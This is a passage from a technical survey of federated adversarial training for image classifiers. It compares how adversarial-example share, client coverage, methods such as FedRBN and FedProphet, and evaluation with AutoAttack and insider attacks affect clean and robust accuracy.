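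Chen and colleagues' method, CalFAT, adjusts each client's loss for its own mix of labels. With this adjustment, mixed training reached 60.23% clean and 28.67% robust accuracy, while adversarial-only training reached 63.91% and 30.72%. Adversarial-only training also did better on both measures with two other adjustments for uneven labels, taken from work on centralized training. Clean examples were less useful once the loss accounted for skewed labels, so with ordinary losses they were probably compensating for some of the damage from that skew.

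On SVHN with skewed labels, mixed and adversarial-only training both failed, with clean accuracies of 19.57% and 19.55% and about the same accuracies under PGD. About 19.6% of the digits in the SVHN test set are ones, so a model that always answers "1" would score almost the same. This looks like the constant classifier that Liu and colleagues describe, and here reducing the share of adversarial examples below 1 was not enough to avoid it.

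### Sweeps of the share

Chen and colleagues also varied r for CalFAT itself, with skewed labels. Robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD rose with every increase in r:

| Dataset | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, robust accuracy (%) | 1.25 | 32.35 | 37.31 | 38.59 | 41.64 |
| CIFAR-100, robust accuracy (%) | 2.60 | 11.08 | 12.19 | 13.01 | 15.39 |

At r = 0.3 the model already had 78% of its final robustness on SVHN and 72% on CIFAR-100. With 10 PGD steps, a batch at r = 0.3 takes 4 times the computation of a clean batch, compared with 11 times at r = 1. The sweep does not include clean accuracy, so it cannot show whether the extra robustness lowered it. The sweep also used the adjusted loss, which limits how far its results apply to ordinary FAT. On SVHN at r = 0.5, CalFAT reached 37.31% robust accuracy, but the unadjusted mixed method never did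 better than a constant classifier.

In *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2023) tested pFedDef, a method that gives each client a personalised model, on CIFAR-10 against adversarial examples made by other clients. As the adversarial share rose, robustness increased and clean accuracy slowly fell, but both changes became minimal above a share of 0.3. Increasing the number of PGD steps had the same effects, which became minimal above 5 steps. They concluded that low values of both give good robustness for little computation, although they used a share of 0.5 and 10 steps in their main experiments.

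The curve may flatten so early because the attacker in these experiments crafts examples on its own model, which differs from the victim's. The victim therefore needs less robustness than it would against an attacker who had its parameters. Kim and colleagues also regenerated the adversarial examples only once every few rounds, so clients trained repeatedly on the same altered images. Their result is weak evidence that a share of 0.3 is enough for a shared model under a direct attack.

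*When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (2026) describes FAML, a meta-learning method for clients with little data. Each client first adapts the shared model to its data (the inner update), then uses the adapted model's loss to improve the shared model (the outer update). Applying the robust loss only in the outer update gave strong robust accuracy and took less computation than attacking examples in both updates.

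In the paper's appendix, Hossain, Fime and Imteaj varied the weight on this robust loss from 0.1 to 0.9. Like λ in FedBAT, this weight serves much the same purpose as r. As the weight rose, robust accuracy improved gradually and clean accuracy declined slightly, but above 0.7 clean accuracy dropped sharply on all four datasets. They considered 0.5 the best compromise on CIFAR-10 and 0.6 the best on SVHN, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST.

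The same appendix includes results for the older methods on IID data, where mixed training reached only 22.50% clean accuracy on SVHN and adversarial-only training 22.20%. If these figures are right, skewed labels cannot be the main reason both methods failed in Chen and colleagues' experiments, and a warm-up like the one on FE-MNIST would be worth trying. However, some entries in the table are puzzling. Mixed training on IID CIFAR-10 has 33.68% accuracy under FGSM and 37.57% under PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. The columns may come from different training runs.

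Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019) ran the most thorough sweep, using central training, in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*. They trained models with ten shares from 0.1 to 1 and five values of ε, repeating each of the 50 combinations ten times. They tested every model at a fixed budget, 0.3 for MNIST and 0.03 for SVHN. Clean accuracy tended to fall as either the share or the training ε increased. Robustness rose up to a point, then fell sharply when both were high. On MNIST, this drop occurred at a share of 1 with ε of 0.3 or more. The drop was more pronounced on SVHN.

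Duesterwald and colleagues attribute the collapse to networks that were too small to fit such strong attacks. As evidence, they cite earlier work that trained a wider network on SVHN at r = 1 and ε = 0.047. Mądry and colleagues also saw small networks fail under strong training attacks. A federation of phones is likely to use small models, so r = 1 is riskier there than in a federation of hospitals with large servers.

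They then searched for the most robust settings, first without restrictions and then with a limit on how much clean accuracy the model could lose compared with ordinary training:

| Dataset | Limit on clean accuracy lost (points) | Share r | Training ε | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | None | 0.86 | 0.49 | 93.4 | 97.4 |
| MNIST | 1.6 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 92.7 | 98.0 |
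| SVHN | None | 0.48 | 0.049 | 40.0 | 70.9 |
| SVHN | 14 | 0.22 | 0.032 | 38.3 | 85.6 |

On SVHN, clean accuracy rose by almost 15 points while robust accuracy fell by 1.7 points. The search changed r and ε together, so the table does not show how much of the gain came from the lower share. Most of the federated sweeps have a different limitation because they vary r at a single ε, although the two settings interact.

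### What holds across the studies

Robustness rises fastest when the share of adversarial examples is low. On FE-MNIST, a final share of 0.5 gave 82% of the robust accuracy that 0.8 did, and the gains also level off in the sweeps by Chen and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues. A client with little computing power that attacks only a third of each batch therefore loses less robustness than it would if robustness rose in proportion to the share. With TRADES on CIFAR-10, a moderate weight likewise gave most of the robustness.

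Clean accuracy usually falls as the share of adversarial examples rises. This happened in the central sweep, on FE-MNIST, in the sweeps of pFedDef and FAML, and on IID CIFAR-10. The exceptions are Chen and colleagues' experiments with skewed labels, where adversarial-only training sometimes gave the higher clean accuracy. Clean accuracy in those experiments was often below 30%, so other factors were lowering it, and the share may have had only a minor effect.

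The best value of r varies much more. It was 0.8 on FE-MNIST and 1 for CalFAT, and the central searches chose shares between 0.22 and 0.86. The values differ partly because Chen and colleagues looked for the highest robust accuracy, while Hossain and colleagues wanted a compromise. The rest of the difference probably comes from the data, network size and budget. Duesterwald and colleagues found that even the shape of the robustness surface differed for each combination of model and dataset, and concluded that no single setting works everywhere.

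Whether training needs a warm-up also depends on the setting. Zizzo and colleagues trained 51 clients on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at r = 0.5 without a warm-up, and Chen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 at r = 1 from the first round. FE-MNIST has more classes than MNIST or CIFAR-10, and its perturbation budget is much larger than is usual for CIFAR-10. Either difference could make early training harder. Starting with a low r is a sensible precaution on new data, since a short warm-up does little harm and needs less computation than full adversarial training.

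### Choosing the share without seeing the data

The best share depends on the data, so a federation would ideally tune it. But Zizzo and colleagues warn that a careful search isn't feasible in every federation because the data is not readily accessible. Duesterwald and colleagues were able to set aside 12,000 examples for validation, and their search methods came close to the best result after about 50 trials.

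The server can still do some tuning without access to clients' data. Each client can hold back some of its examples, attack them using the current model, and report only how many the model classified correctly with and without the attack. The server needs just the totals across clients, which it can collect with secure aggregation. Zizzo and colleagues evaluated their FE-MNIST models by averaging accuracy over users, weighted by each user's number of test examples.

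Computation is a bigger obstacle. Fifty trials of 2,500 rounds would take 125,000 rounds, and at r = 0.8 each client would do about 33 times the work of clean training. Trials that differ only in the final adversarial share can start from the same warmed-up model, as in Kurakin and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, but on FE-MNIST this would save only 8% of the rounds. Stopping bad trials early would save more.

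Small validation sets also limit how finely a federation can tune the share of adversarial examples. With 1,000 held-out examples and a robust accuracy near 30%, the standard error is about 1.5 points. That is small enough to distinguish 27.68% from 33.69% on FE-MNIST, but not 26.27% for mixed training from 26.74% for adversarial-only training on skewed CIFAR-10. Clients with unusual data add more noise if only a few of them report.

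Tuning on public data instead would avoid both problems. However, the most robust setting differed between MNIST and SVHN in the central sweeps, so a share that works on public images may be wrong for the clients' own.

Adjusting the share during a single run takes less computation than a full search. The operator first decides how much clean accuracy the federation can lose, as in Duesterwald and colleagues' search. Clients start at r = 0.1, and the server raises the share in steps while the loss in reported clean accuracy stays within that limit. If accuracy collapses after an increase, the server returns to the last good model and a lower share. None of these studies tested such a rule, and it could settle on a lower share than a full search would. Raising the share too slowly also has a drawback, as the 400-round warm-up on FE-MNIST showed.

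## When only some clients train adversarially

A federation can have some clients train only on clean data. The share of clients that train adversarially, which some papers call coverage, is then a separate setting from r, the adversarial share of a batch.

The share of clients that train adversarially is easy to confuse with the share of adversarial examples in each batch. The formula of Zizzo and colleagues sets the share within each batch, and every client in their first experiments ran PGD. Zhang and colleagues, however, write that Zizzo and colleagues trained adversarially on a proportion of clients and plainly on the others.

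### The effective global share

If client m attacks a share r_m of its n_m examples, it makes n_m·r_m adversarial examples in each pass over its data. The effective share of the whole federation is therefore

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{m=1}^{M} n_m r_m$$

If the clients that train adversarially hold a fraction γ of the data and all use the same adversarial fraction r in their batches, the effective adversarial share is γr. For example, if those clients hold 20% of the data and half of each batch is adversarial, the effective share is 0.1.

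The same number appears in the server's average. Let C_m be client m's average clean loss and A_m its average worst-case loss. When each client takes one gradient step per round, the server follows the gradient of

$$\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{n}\Big[(1-r_m)\,C_m(\theta) + r_m\,A_m(\theta)\Big]$$

The worst-case losses have a total weight of r̄. With IID data, the C_m are roughly equal across clients, and so are the A_m, so the overall objective is approximately the mixed objective J with r = r̄, regardless of which clients train adversarially. With non-IID data, the adversarial weight applies only to the data of the clients that train adversarially.

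Sampling makes the share of clients that train adversarially vary between rounds. If 20 of 100 equal clients train adversarially and the server picks 10 clients at random each round, about one round in ten will contain no adversarial training.

### The same share, but a different model

Suppose two federations each have two clients with equal amounts of IID data. In the even federation, both clients attack half the examples in each batch. In the split federation, one client attacks every example and the other attacks none. The effective share is 0.5 in both.

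Suppose the model has one parameter, with a clean loss of ½θ² and a worst-case loss of 4.5(θ − 1)² + 1. These are the two curves that illustrated client drift earlier, with 1 added to the second to keep the worst-case loss above the clean loss. Here the clients drift apart even though their data is alike, because they train on different losses.

Both federations start at θ = 0 with a learning rate of 0.1. After one local step, both even clients are at 0.45. In the split federation, the clean client stays at 0 and the adversarial client moves to 0.9, so the average is also 0.45. If the clients take a second step before averaging, the even federation reaches 0.675 but the split one reaches only 0.495, because the adversarial client is already close to its optimum and moves only to 0.99.

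The gap remains after many rounds. The last column gives the effective share at which an even federation would settle at the same value as the split federation.

| Local steps per round | Even federation settles at | Split federation settles at | Equivalent even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.900 | 0.839 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.900 | 0.606 | 0.15 |

With ten local steps, the split federation ends up where a federation would if every client trained on only 15% adversarial examples. The direction of the shift depends on which loss is steeper. Here it is the worst-case loss, which therefore has a strong influence when clients take a single step, but averaging nearly converged models gives both optima about equal weight. If the worst-case loss were the flatter one, the split federation would shift towards robustness instead.

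*Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data* varied both settings, so it offers a rough test of this. Roh and Fang trained a network to recognise 105 celebrities from 17,534 photographs, which they divided evenly among five clients. Each client trained for five local epochs per round. Between one and four clients trained adversarially in each round, on 25% to 75% of each batch. Multiplying the two settings gives four pairs of runs with equal effective shares:

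| Fewer clients, larger share | Clean / robust (%) | More clients, smaller share | Clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 client, 50% | 85.7 / 54.1 | 2 clients, 25% | 82.8 / 65.2 |
| 1 client, 75% | 85.1 / 51.6 | 3 clients, 25% | 83.0 / 64.9 |
| 2 clients, 50% | 83.1 / 66.7 | 4 clients, 25% | 71.5 / 70.2 |
| 2 clients, 75% | 80.7 / 67.4 | 3 clients, 50% | 73.9 / 71.9 |

In every pair, spreading the adversarial examples over more clients raised robust accuracy under FGSM and lowered clean accuracy. The split federation in the one-parameter example followed the same pattern, behaving as if its adversarial share were smaller than it was.

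The robust accuracy figures are probably too high. With four clients at 50%, the model scored 30.7% on clean photographs and 74.1% under FGSM, which suggests label leaking. Roh and Fang did not test with PGD and acknowledge that they used only a narrow range of attacks.

Their setup also differs from a federation where some devices are too weak for PGD, because there the same clients must do the attacking every time. They redrew the adversarial clients each round, so every client had to be able to attack its data. They also tried choosing these clients once, at the start, and got lower clean and robust accuracy. They suggest this is because the chosen clients may not take part in a given round.

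### Why some clients cannot afford PGD

Weak devices are the main reason only some clients train adversarially. A client's training time grows with r and T, as in the earlier cost formula, and devices differ widely in speed. *FedProphet* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) simulated federations using real hardware specifications. The devices in its CIFAR-10 experiments ranged from 0.1 to 3.7 trillion operations per second, before subtracting the capacity used by other running programs.

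Memory can be a harder limit than speed. Training VGG16, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 takes 302 MB of memory, and training the larger ResNet-34 on 224 × 224 photographs takes 1,130 MB. Tang and colleagues assumed that other programs leave at most 20% of a device's memory free, so a device with 1 GB would have at most about 200 MB for training. It could still train larger networks by moving parts of them to and from storage, but it would have to do this for every PGD step.

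A smaller network is a poor substitute because adversarial training needs capacity. On Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 256 categories, a network using a fifth of the memory reached 25.64% clean and 13.49% robust accuracy, while the large network reached 46.56% and 19.76%.

### FedRBN: passing on robustness through normalisation statistics

Hong, Wang and colleagues, in *Federated Robustness Propagation*, asked whether clients that can't afford PGD could gain robustness from those that can. Their method, FedRBN, uses the separate batch-normalisation statistics for clean and adversarial inputs described earlier. A client that never makes adversarial examples has no adversarial statistics, so the server estimates them for it. One round works as follows:

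1. The server sends the shared parameters θ to every client. Clients that train only on clean data also receive estimated adversarial means and variances.
2. Each adversarial client runs its clean images through the clean statistics and its PGD examples through the adversarial ones. It trains on the average of the two losses and updates both sets of statistics.
3. Each clean client runs the same clean images through the network twice, once with its own clean statistics and once with the adversarial statistics it received, which it keeps frozen. It trains on (1 − λ) times the first loss plus λ times the second, with λ = 0.5 by default.
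4. All clients upload θ and their clean statistics. Adversarial clients also upload their adversarial statistics.
5. The server averages θ over all clients. For each clean client, it computes a weighted average of the adversarial clients' adversarial statistics, giving more weight to clients whose clean statistics are similar.

Each client ends up with the shared θ and its own statistics. When clean clients face attacks, they use the adversarial statistics they received.

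The weighting in step 5 strongly favors the adversarial clients whose clean statistics are most similar to the clean client's. The server computes the cosine similarity between two clients' clean statistics, averages it over the layers, divides by 0.01 and applies a softmax. If two adversarial clients have similarities of 0.99 and 0.97 to a clean client, their weights are about 88% and 12%. In the theoretical bound that motivates this choice, the robust error that a clean client inherits grows with the distance between its clean data and the data of the clients it borrows from. The published formula also divides the weighted sum by the number of adversarial clients, which is probably a mistake because the weights already add up to 1.

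Hong and colleagues tested FedRBN on two datasets whose clients have the same classes but images from different sources. Digits has five sets of digit images split across 50 clients, and DomainNet has six styles of picture, such as sketches and photographs, split across 30. Training and testing both used 7-step PGD with a budget of 8/255.

| Clients that train adversarially | Plain averaging, clean / robust (%) | FedRBN, clean / robust (%) |
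|---|---|---|
| Digits, all | 86.1 / 58.3 | 84.9 / 62.0 |
| Digits, 20% | 84.6 / 42.6 | 87.3 / 55.8 |
| Digits, only those with MNIST | 84.1 / 38.4 | 86.5 / 58.5 |
| DomainNet, all | 47.4 / 24.6 | 61.6 / 35.7 |
| DomainNet, 20% | 57.8 / 15.4 | 62.5 / 28.1 |
| DomainNet, only those with photographs | 57.9 / 10.7 | 63.9 / 26.4 |

Plain averaging already passes on some robustness. With 20% coverage, the effective share on Digits was 0.1, yet the model kept 73% of the robust accuracy it had at full coverage. This fits the sweeps of r, where robust accuracy rises steeply at small r. FedRBN kept 90%.

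Most of FedRBN's gain on Digits came from the borrowed statistics and the extra loss. At 20% coverage, clean clients that used their own clean statistics and trained without the extra loss had 41.9% robust accuracy. Borrowing an unweighted average of the adversarial statistics raised this to 50.6%, and adding the extra loss raised it to 55.4%. Weighting the average by similarity added only 0.4 points. On DomainNet, borrowed statistics did not help without the extra loss, probably because the image styles differ too much.

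With seven PGD steps, an adversarial client does 9 times the computation of plain training, and a clean client in FedRBN does 2 times. If 20% of clients train adversarially, the average is 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 times, or 38% of the computation needed when all clients do. The measured figure was 39%.

Hong and colleagues also compared adversarial training on only some clients with a less compute-intensive form on every client. The less intensive form was "free" adversarial training, which reuses each gradient computation for both the attack and the parameter update. With about the same total computation, free training with plain averaging reached 47.1% robust and 63.6% clean accuracy on Digits, while FedRBN, which ran full PGD on only a few strong clients, reached 56.1% and 86.2%.

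FedRBN's robustness seems to be real, since it kept 48.3% accuracy on Digits under AutoAttack, compared with 32.9% for plain averaging. That robustness weakens with more local training, though. When Hong and colleagues raised local epochs from 1 to 8 under partial coverage, FedRBN's robust accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.4%. A baseline that keeps each client's normalisation statistics local fell from 50.9% to 30.9%. Clean accuracy also fell, so ordinary drift between different datasets probably accounts for part of the loss.

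FedRBN also has practical drawbacks. The server must know which clients can run PGD, and it needs each client's statistics separately, so secure aggregation cannot hide them. Hong and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the statistics to limit what they reveal.

### Coverage in small quantum models

*RobQFL* (El Maouaki, Innan and colleagues, 2025) varied how many clients trained adversarially, using simulated quantum neural networks. These models encode an image in the state of a few quantum bits (qubits) and train the settings of the operations applied to them. Images from three classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, reduced to 8 × 8 pixels, were divided among fifteen clients. The researchers trained a clean model for 50 rounds, then continued for 30 rounds with 0%, 20%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the clients adversarially perturbing half of each batch, so the effective share ranged from 0 to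 0.5.

With IID data, El Maouaki and colleagues report that 20% to 50% coverage raised accuracy by about 15 points under attacks with budgets up to 0.1, while clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. At coverage of 50% or less, the training budget hardly affected the result because the clean clients dominated the average.

The gains vanished or reversed when the researchers sorted the data by label, so that each client had little more than one class. On Fashion-MNIST, with attack budgets between 0.05 and 0.1, accuracy was 21% when no clients trained adversarially and between 1% and 12% when at least 20% did. El Maouaki and colleagues suggest that clients with different classes produce conflicting updates and that adversarial training worsens the conflict, but they did not test this explanation separately.

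These models are too weak to show how much coverage an ordinary network needs. They had four qubits and reached about 80% clean accuracy on three digits, while ordinary networks reach 99% on all ten. Every model collapsed at budgets of 0.2 or more, and limited capacity alone could explain why adversarial training helped so little.

The group's earlier study, *QFAL* (2025), suggests that the results are also noisy. It used similar models and IID data and tested accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.1:

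| Number of clients | No coverage (%) | 20% coverage (%) | 50% coverage (%) | 100% coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.13 | 44.61 | 41.40 | 39.08 |
| 10 | 37.88 | 37.40 | 38.99 | 42.39 |
| 15 | 32.19 | 40.90 | 39.18 | 35.84 |

The best coverage was 20% with 5 or 15 clients and 100% with 10. Clean accuracy varied even more. With 10 clients and 50% coverage, it was 12 points higher than with no adversarial training, perhaps partly because the adversarial runs lasted 20 rounds longer.

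The reversal with sorted labels is more likely to hold for larger models, because it depends on how the server averages conflicting updates, which is the same for quantum and ordinary networks. But the label split was extreme, and in the FedRBN experiments, where clients had the same classes but different image styles, adversarial training on only some clients still helped.

### Cheaper adversarial training on every client

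Adversarial training can also be made light enough for all the weak devices to run. Using FGSM, as Jia and colleagues still did in 2026, reduces the computation but not the memory, because the client must run the whole network forwards and backwards.

FedProphet, the method of Tang and colleagues, reduces the memory by training the network in pieces:

1. The server cuts the network into modules small enough for the weakest device. VGG16 becomes seven modules of at most 60 MB each.
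2. Clients adversarially train the first module, using a temporary output layer to give it a loss of its own. They then freeze it and train the next module on its outputs.
3. From the second module on, clients run PGD on the features entering the module instead of on the image, so each step passes through only part of the network.
4. Clients with spare memory and speed train several modules together, provided that this takes no longer than one module on the slowest device.

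The difficulty is choosing a budget for attacks on features. A small change to the image may move a module's output z a long way, and the next module has to withstand that movement. Tang and colleagues add a penalty, (μ/2)‖z‖², which makes the module's loss curve upwards in z. If an attack can raise this loss by at most c, and g is the size of the loss gradient at the clean features, the output can move by at most

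$$\lVert\Delta z\rVert_2 \le \frac{g}{\mu} + \sqrt{\frac{2c}{\mu} + \frac{g^2}{\mu^2}}$$

A more robust module (smaller c) therefore passes on a smaller disturbance. In practice, budgets as large as this bound hurt accuracy, so the server starts with a smaller one. It multiplies the average movement that clients measure by a factor, which it raises when robust accuracy lags too far behind clean accuracy.

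Tang and colleagues compared FedProphet with other methods on 100 clients with non-IID data. Most of the clients could not fit training of the whole network in memory. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean / robust (%) | Caltech-256, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network, every client adversarial | 79.74 / 56.76 | 46.56 / 19.76 |
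| FedRolex (each client trains a slimmer version) | 67.14 / 54.13 | 30.18 / 11.78 |
| FedRBN | 84.81 / 42.88 | 78.38 / 3.14 |
| FedProphet | 77.79 / 59.22 | 45.04 / 19.74 |

FedProphet nearly matched training the whole network while using 80% less memory. It was also 2.4 times faster on CIFAR-10 and 10.8 times faster on Caltech-256, mainly because clients no longer had to move data to and from storage. The CIFAR-10 robustness figures are surprisingly high for non-IID clients, given that TRADES reached 56.61% on pooled data, so the differences between methods are more informative than the absolute values.

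FedRBN did badly in this test, especially on Caltech-256, where it had almost no robustness. Few clients could supply adversarial statistics, and clients had different mixes of labels, a condition Hong and colleagues deliberately left out of their study. Borrowed statistics are probably not enough when strong clients are rare and the images are large.

FedProphet also benefits from strong clients. Its robust accuracy on Caltech-256 fell to 14.93% when weak devices were more common, and to 7.93% when no client trained extra modules.

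In *DART* (2025), clients do only clean training, and the server makes the model robust to common corruptions without using their data. The method does not yet target adversarial examples, so it does not replace PGD on clients.

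## Accuracy and robustness of the global model

FAT produces a global model that resists attacks far better than an ordinary one but is less accurate on clean inputs. In most comparisons it also does somewhat worse on both measures than a model trained adversarially on pooled data. Zizzo and colleagues measured this gap with pooled training using 51 equal clients. All the clients took part in every round and turned half of each batch into adversarial examples. The models were tested with untargeted PGD, in which any wrong label counts as a successful attack.

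| Dataset | Budget ε | PGD steps × step size | Central, clean / robust (%) | Federated, clean / robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 40 × 0.01 | 99.15 / 92.76 | 99.09 / 90.92 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.15 | 15 × 0.01 | 89.33 / 80.35 | 88.67 / 69.41 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 10 × 2/255 | 75.20 / 38.58 | 70.29 / 35.59 |

Zizzo and colleagues call the drops modest, which is fair for MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST the error rate under attack rose from about 20% to 31%. On CIFAR-10 the federated model lost 4.9 points of clean accuracy and 3.0 points of robust accuracy.

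This federation should have come close to central training, because each client took only one step per round. The clients' local use of Adam and the small number of updates in each pass over the data may each account for part of the gap. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the federated scores appear to come from the round with the highest robust accuracy. A real federation could not use test results to pick its best round, so it would probably do slightly worse.

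### The price of robustness and the price of federating

Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy even on pooled data, and distributing the training across many clients lowers it further. Separating the two effects requires training models with and without adversarial examples, both centrally and in a federation, but few studies include all four combinations.

Zizzo and colleagues' FE-MNIST experiment compares plain federated, adversarial federated and adversarial central training. In the federated setting, adversarial training with the best warm-up lowered clean accuracy by 10.3 points relative to plain training. Compared with central adversarial training, federated adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 9.8 points and robust accuracy (under PGD with a budget of 0.3) by 3.5 points. The experiment has no plain central model, so it does not show how much adversarial training would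 lower clean accuracy on the pooled data.

The accuracy lost by federating can vary a lot with the number of clients. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with IID data and a perturbation budget of 0.031. Their centrally trained model reached 78.65% accuracy on clean images and 65.41% under FGSM. A federation of five clients did about as well, with 80.76% and 63.07%, but ten clients reached only 66.23% and 51.51%. Both federations trained for 100 rounds of three local epochs. Each of the ten clients held half as much data as each of the five and took half as many steps per round, so the larger federation may have needed more rounds.

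Robust accuracy also depends on when training stops. Zhu and colleagues tested a federation of five clients with non-IID shares of CIFAR-10 against 20-step PGD throughout training. Its robust accuracy dropped sharply in the later rounds, compared with central adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also found that simply adding adversarial training to federated learning can hurt accuracy badly, especially on non-IID data.

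### More steps and more restarts

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may fool the model on images that the first one missed. PGD from a single random point may stop at a low local maximum of the loss. Testers therefore restart it from new random points and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every run. If each run had an independent 2% chance of fooling the model on an image, at least one of 40 runs would succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%.

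The number of steps may partly explain why robust accuracy on FE-MNIST fell by 10–20% under an attack with 100 steps and 40 restarts. With 40 steps of 0.01, a pixel can move at most 0.4, while the allowed range from −0.3 to 0.3 is 0.6 wide. After a random start, about a third of the pixels would be too far from the edge the attack pushes them toward to reach it in 40 steps, but all of them could reach it in 100.

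The stronger test takes 4,000 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 40 for a single 40-step run, so it is practical to run once on a finished model but not on a phone in every round.

### AutoAttack

More PGD steps don't strengthen the attack if the gradient is uninformative. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD overestimates robustness.

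A model can look robust to FGSM only because the gradient of its loss is zero, as the worked example shows. With θ = (2, −1) and a budget of 0.3, FGSM moves the input (0.5, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.5), where the margin is −0.1, so the attack succeeds. Multiplying both parameters by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, so the same altered input would still fool it. But the margin on the clean input is now 80, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds the probability of the correct label to exactly 1. The gradient becomes zero, and FGSM leaves the input unchanged.

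Croce and Hein therefore replaced the cross-entropy loss with one that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs. A network gives each class a score z before it converts the scores into probabilities. Their loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR), is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. If the correct class scores 5 and the next two score 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it stays −0.5 if all the scores are 100 times larger. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

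Their version of PGD, called APGD, also adjusts its own step size. It starts with a step of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled at an unchanged step size, APGD halves the step and returns to the best point so far. The user chooses only the number of steps.

AutoAttack combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if it withstands all of them:

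- APGD on the cross-entropy loss, with 100 steps;
- APGD on a targeted form of the DLR loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn;
- FAB, which searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, again with nine target classes;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients and tries up to 5,000 changes to the image, keeping those that help.

Croce and Hein retested over 50 published models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10 points lower for 13. On the 43 models trained for the maximum norm, the strongest of six versions of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.47% with the DLR loss. Replacing PGD's step rule with APGD's lowered these to 54.00% and 48.53%, a smaller effect than changing the loss.

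AutoAttack is now the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robust models, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). Croce and Hein, who developed AutoAttack, call it a minimum test. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which also uses it, cites a checklist in which Carlini and colleagues call for diverse attacks, evidence that the attacks have converged, and adaptive attacks designed against the particular defence. AutoAttack covers diversity and convergence, but its attacks are fixed, so they cannot be adaptive.

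### What a transfer attack reveals

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, while a black-box attacker lacks them and may instead make adversarial examples on a substitute model, hoping that they transfer to the target. A white-box attacker could use the same examples, so a good white-box attack should always do at least as well. If a transfer attack does better, the white-box attack was too weak to be a valid test of robustness.

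Zizzo and colleagues had a model on which this happened, the one into which a dishonest client had planted gradient masking. They tested it in three ways:

| Test | MNIST, robust accuracy (%) | Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| White-box PGD | 81.99 | 67.41 |
| Examples transferred from another model | 12.64 | 33.74 |
| White-box attack after rescaling the model's outputs | 0.29 | 4.19 |

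The perturbation budgets were 0.3 for MNIST and 0.15 for Fashion-MNIST. Testing with PGD alone would not have revealed that a model had almost no robustness.

Random noise in the test can mislead in a similar way. Dang and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the test images, about three times the attacker's budget of 0.031, because noise disrupts carefully made perturbations. Their ten-client model scored 66.23% on clean images but 76% under two attacks that look for the smallest effective change (C&W and DeepFool) and 77% under PGD. Since the attacks raised accuracy, they were not working. An attacker who knew about the noise could account for it by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. The FGSM scores of their central and federated models also come from noisy tests, so they are useful mainly for comparing those models with each other.

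### Attacks by fellow clients

White-box tests, which assume the attacker has the model's parameters, are realistic in federated learning because every client downloads those parameters. Kim and colleagues give the example of a dishonest client that uses its copy of a spam filter to write messages that get past everyone else's. The same tests can look too pessimistic for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

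Kim and colleagues compared these insiders with an outsider, who has to train a substitute model. They divided the data unevenly among 40 clients and trained for 150 rounds. Clients that trained adversarially perturbed half of their data. Both kinds of attacker used 10 steps of PGD and kept the Euclidean norm of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) within 4.5. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this limit would allow a change of about 0.08 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, more than twice the usual 8/255.

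| Training method | CIFAR-10, clean / insider / outsider (%) | CelebA, clean / insider / outsider (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no adversarial training | 93 / 0 / 2 | 78 / 0 / 13 |
| FAT | 80 / 30 / 77 | 78 / 18 / 69 |
| Each client alone, adversarial | 30 / 28 / 28 | 58 / 35 / 37 |
| pFedDef | 66 / 48 / 62 | 78 / 35 / 61 |

The columns give accuracy on clean inputs, under attack by a fellow client (an insider) and under attack by an outsider. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces. With FAT, an outsider's attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by only 3 points, while an insider's lowered it by 50. On a third dataset, of news articles that the model had to classify as real or fake, FAT's accuracy was 61% under attack by outsiders and zero under attack by insiders.

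In these tests, the outside attacker trained its substitute model with FedAvg from a different random start. An attacker who guessed that the federation used adversarial training, and trained the substitute the same way, might succeed more often, so the scores may overstate the global model's robustness to outside attacks.

### What personalised models change

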